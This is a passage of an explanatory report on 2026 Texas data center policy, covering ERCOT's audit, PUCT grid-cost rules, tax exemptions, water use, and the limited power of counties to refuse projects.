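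Hinojosa's suggestion would have addressed the regulators' lack of authority, because the Legislature could have set limits and given PUCT the power to enforce them. But it would have taken time, and legislators would have had to write the limits without knowing what the projects planned to use. The survey could at least provide that information. For this purpose, the difficulty of checking the answers was a bigger weakness than the lack of a standard for passing.

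### The survey that most operators ignored

Abbott's office complained that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had answered the state, referring to an earlier survey that PUCT developed with the Texas Water Development Board and released in April 2026. The agencies asked operators about their water consumption, cooling, electricity demand and power source. By August 20, 28 companies had responded, according to Inside Climate News.

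If Abbott's figure is based on those 28 responses, the state must have expected answers from more than 280 companies or sites. The exact response rate is uncertain because one company can run several data centers and might answer once for all of them.

It is also unclear whether operators had a legal duty to answer. Abbott wrote of a failure to "comply", which implies such a duty, but Inside Climate News called the survey a request. The state is not known to have fined anyone for ignoring it. In practice, an operator that already had its power could ignore the survey with little consequence.

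The audit drew a very different response. By November, 93 percent of the 465 projects had answered, and only about 33 had not. The large projects probably answered because ERCOT now controlled something they wanted. The medium-sized sites were still free to connect, but most of them must have answered too. If there were still about 157 of them, at least about four in five had responded, even if all 33 missing answers were theirs. It may have helped that ERCOT sent its questions through the utilities, which were still arranging those sites' connections. Publicity may also have helped, since by September a company that ignored the governor risked attention it had not faced in April.

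ERCOT sent the audit's questions only to projects that had not yet switched on, so the audit did not replace the April survey, which had asked operators about their existing facilities. Developers had to describe their future water use in detail, even if they held only an option on land. Operators that had ignored the April survey received no new questions about data centers that had been using water for years. The audit did not seek measurements from running sites, though these would have been the best check on the developers' forecasts.

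### What the companies' pledges were worth

While ERCOT prepared its questions, companies declared their support for Abbott. By August 10, those that had committed to his terms included Skybox Datacenters, a Dallas developer, and Mara, a bitcoin miner that also develops large data centers (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). By August 14, at least 43 companies building data centers had made statements of support, Cobler reported. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had also promised to address concerns about energy and water. The following week, Abbott announced that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include CoreWeave and Crusoe, would also comply.

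More companies had therefore publicly backed Abbott by mid-August than had answered the April survey, though some may have done both. A statement of support is quick to write and pleases the governor, while the survey required figures that lawmakers and neighbors might use against the company.

The pledges do not appear to be binding. Companies made them in public statements, which Abbott's office repeated in its press releases, and regulators and neighbors normally cannot enforce such statements. The pledges also committed the companies to less than Abbott implied when he said he had set "clear guardrails" that would protect water and neighborhoods. His August letter mostly required developers to provide information, which any large project in Batch Zero had a strong reason to provide anyway.

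In his June directive, Abbott asked for more, including that data centers pay for the infrastructure that serves them. A promise to pay could bind a company if the utility wrote it into the connection agreement or a county made it a condition of a tax abatement. Suppose the ranch developer announced that its site would never use the town's water. Officials could enforce that promise if the county's abatement agreement included it and gave the county the right to take the money back. With only the announcement, they could complain or refuse to work with the company again.

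Hinojosa described the pledges as political help, saying Abbott was "now desperately seeking their help to save his own political career". The companies also had a business reason to cooperate, because the governor could make their next project difficult. A company acting on either motive would have less reason to keep its promises after Abbott left office, though neither motive makes the promises false.

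### What the delay cost

On August 14 Seely said ERCOT still hoped to finish the Batch Zero study by its original April 2027 deadline. Six days later he told PUCT, "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027", according to Utility Dive (2026). He gave no new date. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought the 2027 legislative session could cause further delays, presumably because new laws might change the rules partway through.

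ERCOT's long-term demand forecast was late, which delayed its reliability assessment and might also delay a December report comparing expected demand with supply. Abbott had ordered the audit because he feared that data centers would endanger the grid. The audit postponed the studies that would have shown how serious the danger was, though they should be more accurate when they appear.

On August 6, before ERCOT had given a timetable, Patel reported BloombergNEF's estimate that the pause would delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost up to $15 billion. Any such estimate depends heavily on how long the pause lasts.

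Dividing the cost by the capacity gives about $300 million per gigawatt, or $150 million for the 500-megawatt ranch project. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is less than 1 percent of the project's construction cost. If the buildings and equipment lost their value evenly over five years, a finished ranch site standing idle would lose $150 million in about two weeks. BloombergNEF's total therefore makes sense only if most of the delayed sites were far from finished. They probably were, because 49.8 gigawatts is more than seven times the capacity of the 17 sites due to switch on in 2026.

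Losses could differ widely from this average, and the sites closest to opening stood to lose the most for each megawatt delayed. Suppose the ranch developer had finished the first 100 megawatts, at a cost of $4 billion, on the day of Abbott's letter. On the same assumption, the idle equipment would have lost about $300 million in value by December 17, when PUCT was due to discuss the audit. A developer still drawing up plans for a 2030 opening might have lost only some interest and legal fees.

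### The findings due in December

ERCOT planned to gather information in August and September, then use October and November for follow-up questions and corrections before filing both reports on December 10.

Under this timetable, the findings were due five weeks after the November 3 election, so Texans voted knowing that an audit was under way, but not how many projects had failed it or how much water the rest planned to use. ERCOT had a practical reason for the schedule, since several hundred developers needed time to reply and correct mistakes. But the schedule also meant Abbott did not have to decide before the vote what to do about projects that gave unsatisfactory answers.

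On December 7 the findings were still due "later this week", according to Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026). Joshua Rhodes, an energy expert at the University of Texas, told the outlet that he most wanted to see developers' plans for cooling, water use, winning local support, and paying for new power lines and substations.

The eligibility report will matter most to developers, because ERCOT had said it would pause switching on large data centers until that check was complete. Pillsbury advised clients not to count on ERCOT resuming automatically, and to write both ERCOT's verification and any approval needed from PUCT into their contracts as conditions for getting power.

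## Whether data centers pay their own way in power, taxes and water

In an August 14 release from the Office of the Texas Governor (2026), Abbott said his guardrails made data centers "pay their own way" and kept them from passing costs on to Texas families. He never defined the phrase, and it has to mean something different for power, taxes and water. A data center pays its own way in power if nobody else's electric bill rises because of it, in taxes if it pays what another business would owe on the same purchases and property, and in water if its neighbors don't run short or have to pay for new supplies.

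### The June 10 letter

Abbott's June 10, 2026, letter to Gleeson and Vegas was his fullest account of what he wanted. It contained four instructions, two of them with dates.

| Instruction | Deadline | What the regulators did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make sure that connecting data centers reduces household electric bills | None | PUCT proposed new transmission charges, but it does not set the price of electricity |
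| Make data centers pay for all of their electric infrastructure | None | PUCT proposed charging them for the line to the site and asked for comments on wider upgrades |
| Review existing powers and report to the governor | July 17 | Gleeson replied on July 17 |
| Start action to reduce households' transmission costs | July 31 | PUCT issued its proposal on July 9 |

The first instruction requires data centers to do more than cover the costs they cause. Covering only those costs would leave household bills unchanged, and Abbott wanted bills to fall.

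The regulators met both deadlines, mostly with work they had already begun. Abbott said in a July 24 release that the agencies were putting his direction "into action" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, 2026). But The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most of the policies in Gleeson's reply predated the letter and came from the 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* (Webb, 2026) reported that PUCT staff had outlined minimum charges for large users on May 7. Senate Bill 6 had also set a December 31, 2026 deadline for the work on transmission charges. Observers quoted in E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* thought the letter was unlikely to derail the data centers preparing to connect.

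Abbott also promised to work with the Legislature on six changes. The first would write the infrastructure payments into law. Others would require data centers to add to the state's power supply, use water-efficient cooling in new buildings, report their electricity and water use every year, and meet setback and noise reduction rules. He also pledged to "repeal sales tax exemptions", though his press release the same day used softer wording, describing a phaseout of "outdated" incentives. The Legislature does not meet until January 2027, the month Abbott leaves office, so his successor and the lawmakers will decide whether the changes become law.

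Gleeson asked lawmakers to have large users register with the state and to let regulators contact a data center directly in an emergency instead of going through its utility. He also asked them to extend a law on foreign-linked companies' access to critical infrastructure. These changes would help regulators run the grid, but they would not determine who pays for it.

### The line, the network and the electricity

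A data center can add to other people's electric bills in three ways. First, suppose the 500-megawatt ranch project needs ten miles of new line and a substation. Nobody else may ever use them, so the case for charging the developer is simple. Second, the project may require work on the shared transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power around the state. Third, it will buy a lot of electricity, which can raise the price for everyone.

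The Public Utility Commission of Texas' July *Proposal for Publication* (2026) would require the developer to pay for the ranch's own line in cash, with no discount, and would bar the utility from adding the cost to other customers' rates. The rule would apply only to connection agreements signed after it took effect.

It is harder to judge whether data centers pay their share of the shared network, because Texas pools its cost. PUCT approves what each transmission utility may recover in a year, and customers across ERCOT share the total. Under the method in use when PUCT made its proposal, called "four coincident peak" or 4CP, each customer's share depends on how much power it uses at the moment grid-wide demand is highest in each of June, July, August and September. A customer's own peak doesn't count if it comes at another time.

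A large user with the right meter can lower its share by using less power during those four 15-minute peaks, since that one hour of demand sets its charge for the whole year. Nobody knows beforehand which afternoon will be the month's peak, so a company has to cut its use on many hot days to be sure they include all four.

At an illustrative network charge of $50,000 a year per megawatt of peak demand, the ranch project would owe $25 million a year if it ran at full power through the peaks and nothing if it shut down for all of them. But shutting down for the 50 hours described earlier would waste about $23 million of the equipment's value, so an AI data center would gain little. A crypto miner would gain a lot because its machines cost far less per megawatt.

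One reasonable argument for letting them do it is that utilities build much of the network to carry the highest load, so a customer who stays off at the peak needs less of it. But the lines to West Texas are also needed in off-peak months such as April, and PUCT's staff thought the argument fitted large new loads poorly. In a draft report that Mondaq summarized, they wrote that flexible users such as crypto mines need "significant transmission system investment" and can cut back quickly without much disruption to their business.

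### When a data center raises household bills and when it lowers them

This example uses invented round numbers. The network costs $4 billion a year, and total demand at the peaks is 80 gigawatts. Ten million homes account for half of that demand, so each pays $200 a year toward the network. When the ranch project connects, the utilities have to upgrade the shared lines. Each year, customers pay perhaps a tenth of an upgrade's construction cost to cover the utility's borrowing, profit, taxes and upkeep.

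| Yearly cost of upgrades | Demand the data center pays for | Each home's yearly charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No data center, no upgrades | None | $200.00 |
| $10 million | 500 megawatts | $199.25 |
| $10 million | None, because it shuts down at the peaks | $200.50 |
| $50 million | 500 megawatts | $201.24 |
| $50 million | None, because it shuts down at the peaks | $202.50 |

Household bills fall only in the second row. There, the data center brings in about $25 million a year and the upgrades cost $10 million, which leaves about $15 million to reduce everyone else's share. In the fourth row, the data center pays the same charge as any other customer, but bills still rise because the upgrades cost twice what it contributes. So making a data center pay for its full demand does not guarantee Abbott's result.

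The amounts are small because this is one project on a very large grid. If there were 120 such projects, totaling 60 gigawatts, and each needed $50 million a year of upgrades and paid for its full demand, a home's charge would rise from $200 to about $286. If each needed only $10 million, the charge would fall to about $149. In practice, upgrade costs would not rise in proportion to the number of projects, since one new line can serve several sites and developers build at the cheapest locations first.

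In June 2025 Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, asked to raise its rates by $834 million a year, which would add $7.90 a month to an average home bill. It tied the request to rapid growth, according to *Agency Highlights*, and later settled the case in principle. Oncor's growth includes new homes and factories as well as data centers, so the figure doesn't show how much data centers alone add to a household's bill.

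### What PUCT has changed

PUCT's July proposal would make the ranch project pay for 500 megawatts even if it shut down during the grid's peaks. A large user's minimum bill would depend on the highest of three figures: the demand in its contract, its own highest demand in the past year, and its demand at the grid's peaks. It would pay monthly on this basis for 20 years, starting when the utility had the capacity ready, even if the developer had not switched anything on.

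The proposal also replaces the four summer peaks with twelve monthly ones. This probably helps households, whose air conditioning makes up an unusually large share of demand on August afternoons. A factory or data center that runs steadily makes up a larger share of the peak in a mild month like April. Electric heating raises households' share in January, so their saving may be modest.

For a new data center, though, the minimum bill matters more than the number of peaks. Its drawback is that if the ranch developer pays for 500 megawatts however much it uses, the network charge no longer gives it a reason to cut back on the hottest afternoons, when doing so helps the grid most. High electricity prices would still give it one. The Texas Tribune reported that PUCT and ERCOT were also developing a program to encourage data centers to use less power before an expected emergency.

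The largest gap concerns upgrades to the shared network. Masum (2026) pointed out in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that the proposal clearly charges a developer for the wires at its own site but leaves open who pays for work farther away. PUCT asked for comments on whether the developer's share should include upgrades that a batch study recommends for a particular load.

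In the example, that change would lower a home's charge to $198.76 regardless of what the upgrades cost, because the developer would pay for them and also contribute to the existing network. It comes closest to what Abbott asked for in June. The objection is that a new high-voltage line rarely serves only one customer. If the ranch developer pays for the line, and a factory and 20,000 homes connect to it later, the developer would be subsidizing them. PUCT could require later users to repay part of the cost, but engineers and lawyers would then have to argue over which project made each upgrade necessary.

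Joshua Rhodes, a University of Texas energy researcher, told The Texas Tribune in July that how large users would pay for infrastructure was "not fully resolved yet". The Public Utility Commission of Texas expected to finish the cost rules by December 2026, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*.

The commission softened a related rule for developers before adopting it on September 18, during the pause. The final connection standards dropped the proposed non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for switching on, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Dropping the fee saved the ranch developer $25 million. The July proposal would have required utilities to use that money to reduce the network costs everyone shares, which would have given each home on the invented grid above a one-time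 saving of $1.25.

Novaknown's blog post *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) objected more to the new deadlines. A project can run up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to tell ERCOT that the capacity is going unused. Whether the delay hurts other customers depends on the cost rules. If the minimum bill takes effect, the ranch developer would pay about $50 million at the example's rate for two years of unused capacity, but other developers would still have to do without that capacity.

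### The price of electricity

None of these rules covers the largest part of a typical household bill, the electricity itself. In ERCOT's wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price for all of them. When data centers raise demand faster than companies build plants, ERCOT has to use more expensive plants more often.

An average Texas home uses about 14,600 kilowatt-hours a year. If data centers raised the price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, that home's annual bill would rise by $73, far more than any single project in the table adds. Many people would start paying the increase later because they have fixed-price contracts.

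Power prices could also fall if the ranch developer built a 500-megawatt gas plant and sold power from it whenever the data center needed less. Abbott sought this when he pledged to make data centers add to the state's capacity. The pledge would need a new law, and a plant that opened three years after the data center would not lower prices in the meantime. PUCT can decide how to divide the cost of wires, but it has no comparable way to ensure that a new customer lowers the price of power, so it could not fully carry out the first instruction in Abbott's letter.

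### The sales tax exemption

Texas gave data centers their first sales tax exemption in 2013, through House Bill 1223. The 2015 law that Abbott signed added a longer one for the largest projects. A qualifying company does not pay the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and other eligible purchases. If $12 billion of the ranch project's $20 billion went to eligible equipment, the exemption would be worth $750 million when the site opened, and the developer would save again each time it replaced the chips.

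The tax break for data centers has cost far more than legislators expected. The first estimate for 2014 and 2015 was nearly $15 million, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers* (2026). *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reported that the actual cost stayed between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022. It passed $150 million in 2023 and reached at least $1.3 billion in 2026.

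The comptroller, the state's chief tax official, forecast in 2025 that the sales tax exemption for data centers would cost $3.2 billion over two years, up from the office's 2023 projection of about $180 million for a two-year budget. Cobler and Mahajan wrote that the $3.2 billion covered the next two years, while *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (Gainey, 2026) put it in the 2028–29 budget. Brad Reynolds, the office's chief revenue estimator, told a Senate committee on July 27 that the office had approved "vastly, vastly more" sites since the forecast and that the next estimate would be "significantly higher". The office had certified 59 more sites in 2026 and expected to add about ten a month, according to *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026).

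The state also knows little about whether companies meet the exemption's conditions. A data center gets the exemption immediately and has five years to meet the investment and job requirements. By July the comptroller had audited 20 of 138 qualified sites and found six in breach. At least four of those had created too few jobs, although the law requires only 20 at an ordinary site and 40 at a large one. Another was too small, and one reported that it had lost its power agreement. All six have to repay the tax. The 20 audited sites were presumably among the older ones, so newer and larger sites may do better or worse.

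Defenders of the exemption have three reasonable arguments. Texas already exempts much of the machinery that factories buy, so a tax on servers would treat a data center worse than a car plant. Other states offer similar breaks, so a 6.25 percent tax on $12 billion of equipment could affect where a developer builds. And the comptroller's figure overstates the lost revenue, because it counts tax on purchases that some companies would have made elsewhere if Texas had taxed them.

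The exemption's net cost depends on how many projects it attracted. If a tenth of the projects would have gone elsewhere without it, the state would otherwise have collected nine-tenths of the $3.2 billion. Nobody knows the true share, but developers had other strong reasons to choose Texas, and several rival states have been cutting their own subsidies. The state also recovers little from the projects it does attract, since Texas has no personal income tax and property tax goes to local governments.

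The industry did not strongly oppose Abbott's proposals at first. Cooke's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* reports that, after the governor's June letter, the Data Center Coalition said it was comfortable with the proposals and that its members already did much of what he was asking. Those proposals included repealing a tax break. The coalition may have been referring only to the rules on power and water, or it may have decided that June was a bad time to argue with the governor about the tax break.

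Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, called the new costs "unsustainable" and told Cobler and Mahajan that she planned to look at a bill to repeal or review the exemption. If repeal applied only to new applicants, sites that already had certificates could keep using them, some for nearly 20 years. The state would save money slowly, and developers would have a strong incentive to apply before the law changed.

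### Local abatements

Abatements, the property tax waivers that counties and cities grant, are separate from the sales tax exemption, and the comptroller's $3.2 billion does not include them. The ranch project's 80 percent abatement would save the developer $32 million in the first year, and $320 million over ten years if the property kept its value.

Counting the sales tax on the first set of equipment, the developer would avoid about $1.07 billion, or 5 percent of the project's cost. Such a data center would not be paying its own way in the plain sense of the phrase, even if it covered all its grid costs.

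County officials can reply that if they held out for $40 million a year instead of $8 million, the developer would build in the next county and they would get nothing. That is sometimes true, but only the developer knows when. The next county is in the same position, so Texas taxpayers as a whole can lose money when counties compete for a project that was coming to the state anyway. The Legislature could limit this by capping abatements statewide. It has already ended one property tax break, known as Chapter 313, which let manufacturers avoid school taxes and was costing more than $1 billion a year.

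### Water at the site and at the power plant

Texas has few measurements of how much water its data centers use because most of the industry has not reported it, according to Martinez and Ford (2026) in *Texas’ crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law*. Any statewide figure therefore relies on assumptions for now. ShaVonne Herndon of COURIER Texas reported that the Public Utility Commission of Texas was to share the results of its April survey with the water board and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, and that a final report was due at the end of 2026.

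A data center's electricity use can provide a rough upper limit on its cooling water use, because nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would need some 400 gallons per megawatt-hour, plus water to flush out the minerals left behind. The estimates below use 475 gallons per megawatt-hour.

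Power plants use water too. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. Coal and nuclear plants use two or three times as much, while wind and solar use almost none. ERCOT's mix probably averages near 200 gallons. The estimates assume that this average won't change and that every site runs at full power all year.

| Data centers running | Evaporated on site, billion gallons a year | Used by power plants, billion gallons a year |
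| --- | --- | --- |
| The ranch project, 0.5 gigawatts | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| All large loads running in April 2026, 5.9 gigawatts | 25 | 10 |
| A possible 60 gigawatts | 250 | 105 |

Texas uses roughly 5 trillion gallons of water a year, most of it on farms and in cities. On these assumptions, the large loads running in April evaporated at most about half a percent of that on site. The true share is probably much lower, because the 5.9 gigawatts includes crypto mines, many of which use air cooling, and few sites rely on evaporation all year. Cooling 60 gigawatts of load by evaporation would take about 5 percent, a serious amount in a state that already plans for shortages.

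Statewide shares can make a local problem look small. The ranch project would need 5.7 million gallons a day, the same as 19,000 homes using 300 gallons each. A rural town of 10,000 people might use 1.5 million gallons a day. The developer could pay full price for its water and still leave such a town short in a drought, because the payment would not refill the aquifer in time. Treated wastewater or a new well field might solve this, if the developer paid for it and no one else relied on that source.

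### What closed-loop and air cooling save

In June Abbott promised to require "water-efficient technologies such as closed-loop cooling systems" in all new data centers. A closed-loop system reuses its liquid, but how much water it saves depends on how it releases heat. Some systems use cooling towers, which evaporate water. Others use dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator and lose almost no water. A law that required only a "closed loop" would allow either type.

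Air cooling can also avoid nearly all on-site water use. It works well for ordinary servers, but engineers pack AI chips so tightly that air alone often cannot cool them enough. Many new sites therefore bring liquid to the chips and use air only to cool the liquid.

Dry systems need more electricity than evaporative ones, particularly in Texas, because a radiator, unlike evaporation, can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On a 105-degree afternoon, a dry system may have to run its fans hard or switch on refrigeration equipment. The extra electricity depends on the design and on how warm the chips can safely run.

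If dry cooling added 10 percent to the ranch project's yearly electricity use, power plants would evaporate about 90 million more gallons of water to supply the extra power, while the site would save about 2.1 billion gallons.

Saving water increases the site's demand for electricity. The extra 10 percent averages 50 megawatts, and the site would need more than that on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is often near its summer peak. If the connection is limited to 500 megawatts, the developer has to run fewer chips or bring extra power. Abbott wanted data centers to use less water and put less strain on the grid, but these aims conflict in July and August. In a dry county with a strong grid connection, saving water probably matters more.

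### Penalties for not reporting

On September 14 Abbott told the state's water board to "impose legal consequences" on large water users, including data centers, that had failed to report how much they used. His office said that major users "appear to have committed civil and criminal violations" (Kearney, 2026, *Texas moves to penalize data centers for water violations*). Kearney and Crooks described the penalties as retroactive, since they concerned reports that companies already owed.

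Some headlines made the order sound broader than it was. ABC13 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for data center penalties* (2026) described it as targeting data centers that don't comply with state water laws. But the violations Abbott's office alleged were failures to report, so, as with the audit, a company could use a lot of water and still comply by reporting it. *Texas data centers could face penalties over water reporting* (Ardary, 2026) said the order covered major water users in general.

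Under the Texas Water Code, failing to return the water board's survey is a Class C misdemeanor, the lowest grade of offense in the state, with a maximum fine of $500. A company that doesn't return it also becomes ineligible for the board's funding and for certain state water permits. The permit restriction could hurt a developer that planned to draw from a river, but many data centers buy their water from a city and don't need such a permit. Martinez and Ford concluded that existing law gave officials limited leverage, even though the officials had promised tougher enforcement.

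A $500 fine gives the owner of a $20 billion project no reason to disclose figures that might turn a town against it. The threat of losing a grid connection probably made most projects answer the audit, but it has little force against a data center that is already running.

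## Whether a community can refuse a data center

Abbott told ABC in August that a company wanting to run a data center in Texas must "first get the approval of those in local communities", Lichtenberg reported. Trump also appealed to local wishes, but he was referring to communities that accept data centers.

Texas law doesn't contain the requirement Abbott described. Cities can often keep a data center out, but counties usually can't. The August order didn't require ERCOT to reject projects that residents opposed.

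### Who speaks for a community

Local consent means that the people who would live with a project, or the officials they elect, agree to it before it goes ahead. Consent could come from the nearest neighbors, the city council, all the voters, or the commissioners court, which is a county's elected governing body. Abbott did not say which of them had to approve, and they often disagree.

In July 2025, commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, voted 3-1 to support a business they knew only as "Project Patriot". By January 2026, residents were filling the chamber to oppose data centers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas gives county residents no general right to force a referendum on a project, so they have to wait for an election. In Hood County's next election, the only candidate for county judge, the official who leads the commissioners court, called himself "a solid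 no" on data centers.

Some of the people most affected by a data center can't vote for the officials who decide whether to approve it. Brian and Laura Crawford's garden is about 600 yards from the proposed Comanche Circle campus, which would cover 2,100 acres of Hood County. According to a photo caption, their home is in Somervell County, so they can't vote for the Hood County commissioners who gave the project conditional approval.

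### What cities and counties can do

Cities can zone land, dividing it into districts and listing the uses allowed in each. San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, has used this power against data centers twice. In February 2026, a rezoning request for a $1.5 billion data center failed 5-2, The Texas Tribune reported. In June, the city made all data centers ineligible under its zoning laws, and Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston, promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

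A city's zoning applies only within its limits, and since 2019 Texas cities have generally needed landowners' consent to annex more land. A developer that San Marcos rejects can therefore look for land just outside the city. In June 2026 The Texas Tribune found that nearly half of the state's planned data centers were in unincorporated areas, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Some accounts put the planned share above half.

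Texas counties have only the powers that state law grants them expressly or by necessary implication. *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), from the Texas Attorney General's office, applied this principle to a moratorium on solar farms that Franklin County was considering. It found no statute authorizing the moratorium and concluded that a court would probably not interpret the county's road and health powers to include one. The health law, for instance, lets a county "enforce" existing laws but not write new ones.

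The opinion covered only those road and health laws. It doesn't bind the courts, though judges often give such opinions some weight. Gary Smith, a lawyer for residents fighting the solar farms, said it had "no legal effect whatsoever", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023).

An ordinary county still has some influence over the 500-megawatt ranch project. The attorney general's opinion is the source for the road and health powers described below, and Compute Law Blog, a legal site that names no author, is the source for the account of subdivision review.

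| Power | What the county can do | Likely effect on the ranch project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax abatement | Refuse it or attach conditions | Costs the developer up to $320 million over ten years |
| Roads | Control entrances, set load limits with the state's agreement, require bonds for damage by overweight trucks | Makes construction slower or more expensive |
| Subdivision review | Check streets, drainage and utility easements when an owner divides land | May not apply if the developer buys the whole ranch |
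| Public health | Enforce existing health laws | Little before the site opens |

The abatement matters most, but $320 million is 1.6 percent of the project's $20 billion cost. Refusing it might send a hesitant developer to the next county but would not stop a determined one. Brazoria County, on the Gulf Coast, voted down an abatement for a 620-megawatt data center and gas plant in March. The Texas Tribune reported that the county's top official, Matt Sebesta, warned angry residents that the county had virtually no other tools.

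### Noise, light and traffic

Zoning usually handles these complaints, and a county without it has few substitutes. When Hood County residents objected to the AI projects, they had in mind a bitcoin mine that opened outside Granbury, the county seat, in 2022. Neighbors have complained of its constant noise ever since, according to Industrial Info Resources.

State law presumes noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, roughly the level of a gas lawn mower. Cooling fans that run all night can keep a family awake at much lower levels. Counties can regulate outdoor lighting mainly near observatories and military bases, so most cannot regulate a data center's security lights.

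Traffic is worst during construction. One Hood County proposal expected 2,000 workers at the peak and 220 permanent staff, so most of the truck traffic would end at about the time the data center's fans started running.

Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* argues that lawmakers should check whether existing remedies, such as nuisance law, are enough before giving counties new powers. Nuisance law protects people whose neighbors substantially interfere with the use of their land. But it is a poor substitute for deciding beforehand how far a data center's fans should be from homes, because a homeowner usually has to wait until the noise starts, then pay for experts and lawyers against a much richer opponent. A judge is also more likely to award money than to shut down a $20 billion site.

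### Hood County's attempts to slow projects

Hood County has more power to regulate land use than most Texas counties. A 1999 state law lets it protect the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, so developers there submit concept plans for review. By June 2026, they had proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres in the county, which has 62,000 people.

Commissioner Dave Eagle argued that the 1999 law allowed a six-month moratorium. Before the vote on February 10, the county attorney read out a letter from Bettencourt and state representative Jared Patterson. In the letter, they asked Attorney General Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium, Texas Scorecard reported. The moratorium failed 3-2.

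Eagle took the letter as a threat, but it is hard to know whether it changed any votes, because two of the three commissioners who voted no had been warning about lawsuits anyway. A second attempt at a moratorium failed by the same margin on February 24, and the commissioners decided to ask Paxton whether they had the authority to impose one, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026). Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* shows that Delta County's attorney has asked Paxton's office similar questions about data centers, solar farms and wind farms.

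In March the commissioners tried stricter rules instead. They required developers to disclose more about water, power and drainage, and let buildings and pavement cover only 10 percent of a property, down from 50. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, said the aim was to be strict "so none of them come".

The commissioners also revoked their approval of an 862-acre project called Fort Spunky after a local water utility refused to supply it. The developer, Pacifico Energy, sued, arguing that the county had no power to reject the project over water. Other developers sued because the county had twice delayed votes on two projects, Red and Yellow. They claimed the two projects would create 60,000 jobs, which is not believable because that is almost one job for every resident of the county.

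In July a Hood County judge dismissed a suit seeking automatic approval of two projects, apparently Red and Yellow, and let the county keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The developers, who had argued that their plans counted as approved because the county missed its legal deadlines, appealed. Texas Policy Research notes that the ruling mostly concerned procedure and did not establish any broad county power over data centers. The ruling helps a county that wants more time to review a plan but offers much less guidance on whether a county can refuse one.

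### Hill County's short moratorium

On May 12, Hill County, which has no watershed law like Hood's, approved a pause of up to a year. According to The Lakelander (2026), the commissioners had received legal advice that counties lacked this authority and that even cities could impose at most two three-month moratoriums. But Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the law lacked "a good test case" and that the county was on good legal ground because its pause had an end date and a public health purpose.

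The developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million on May 27. It said the county had exceeded its powers and that the moratorium threatened the company's ability to meet the state's requirements for a grid connection. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously replaced the moratorium with their checklist.

Goldenstein reported that County Judge Shane Brassell still called the moratorium a success because some of the less honest developers had left and the county had gained time to learn about others. That is a benefit, though Brassell had an obvious interest in making the retreat look good. Hays Free Press quotes Paterson, who now expected no other county to try a moratorium, as saying that "you basically just get clubbed with a ridiculous amount of money".

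No court decided whether Hill County was right. The lack of a test case favors developers, because even a county that might well win can be unable to risk losing $100 million.

### Why residents find out late

Developers often buy land, or an option to buy it, through a separate company set up for the project, so property records may show only that company's name. They also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before sharing details. Developers do this for ordinary commercial reasons. If landowners learned that Google was buying, they would raise their prices, and a competitor might bid for the same site.

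Nondisclosure agreements can keep people from getting the information they need to object to a data center. Hood County's commissioners voted to support Project Patriot without being told it was a data center. An economic development official from Granbury said a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from answering questions about the company. In their letter of support, the commissioners also signaled that they would be willing to waive the project's property taxes.

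The Crawfords got their first firm evidence of Comanche Circle that October, when a sign went up on a fence near their home. It announced an application for a state air permit for a power plant. The developer, Sailfish, still had not named the company that would run the data center when The Texas Tribune published its investigation the following June. Six of the seven concept plans that developers had submitted to the county included no estimate of power use, and two included no estimate of water use.

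Texas law generally holds a project to the rules in force when the developer files its first permit application, so if residents learn about a data center after that, any new rules officials pass may not apply to it. Texas requires 30 days' public notice before a vote on a tax abatement, but residents don't get that notice if the developer doesn't ask for an abatement.

State records could partly fill the gap, but PUCT has sued to withhold the most useful information in them. Its April survey asked each data center for its county and regional water planning area. According to Martinez and Goldenstein, the commission argued in its October 5 lawsuit that terrorists could combine those two details with the answers on power demand, water sources and the infrastructure serving each site. The commission did not ask to keep the whole survey secret.

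Security is a good reason to withhold a list of substations and water mains, but a weak reason to withhold the name of a county. Data centers are huge and visible from the road, and Google and Abbott announced the counties of three campuses at a public event. PUCT could protect the sites by withholding the details of their infrastructure while still naming the county. Without the county, a resident could read that a data center in Texas used a great deal of groundwater but not know whether it was nearby.

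### A shared aquifer

Suppose a county wants the ranch project for its tax revenue, while people in the next county fear it will drain the aquifer they share. The commissioners can consent for their own residents, but they can't sensibly consent for neighbors who would get none of the tax revenue.

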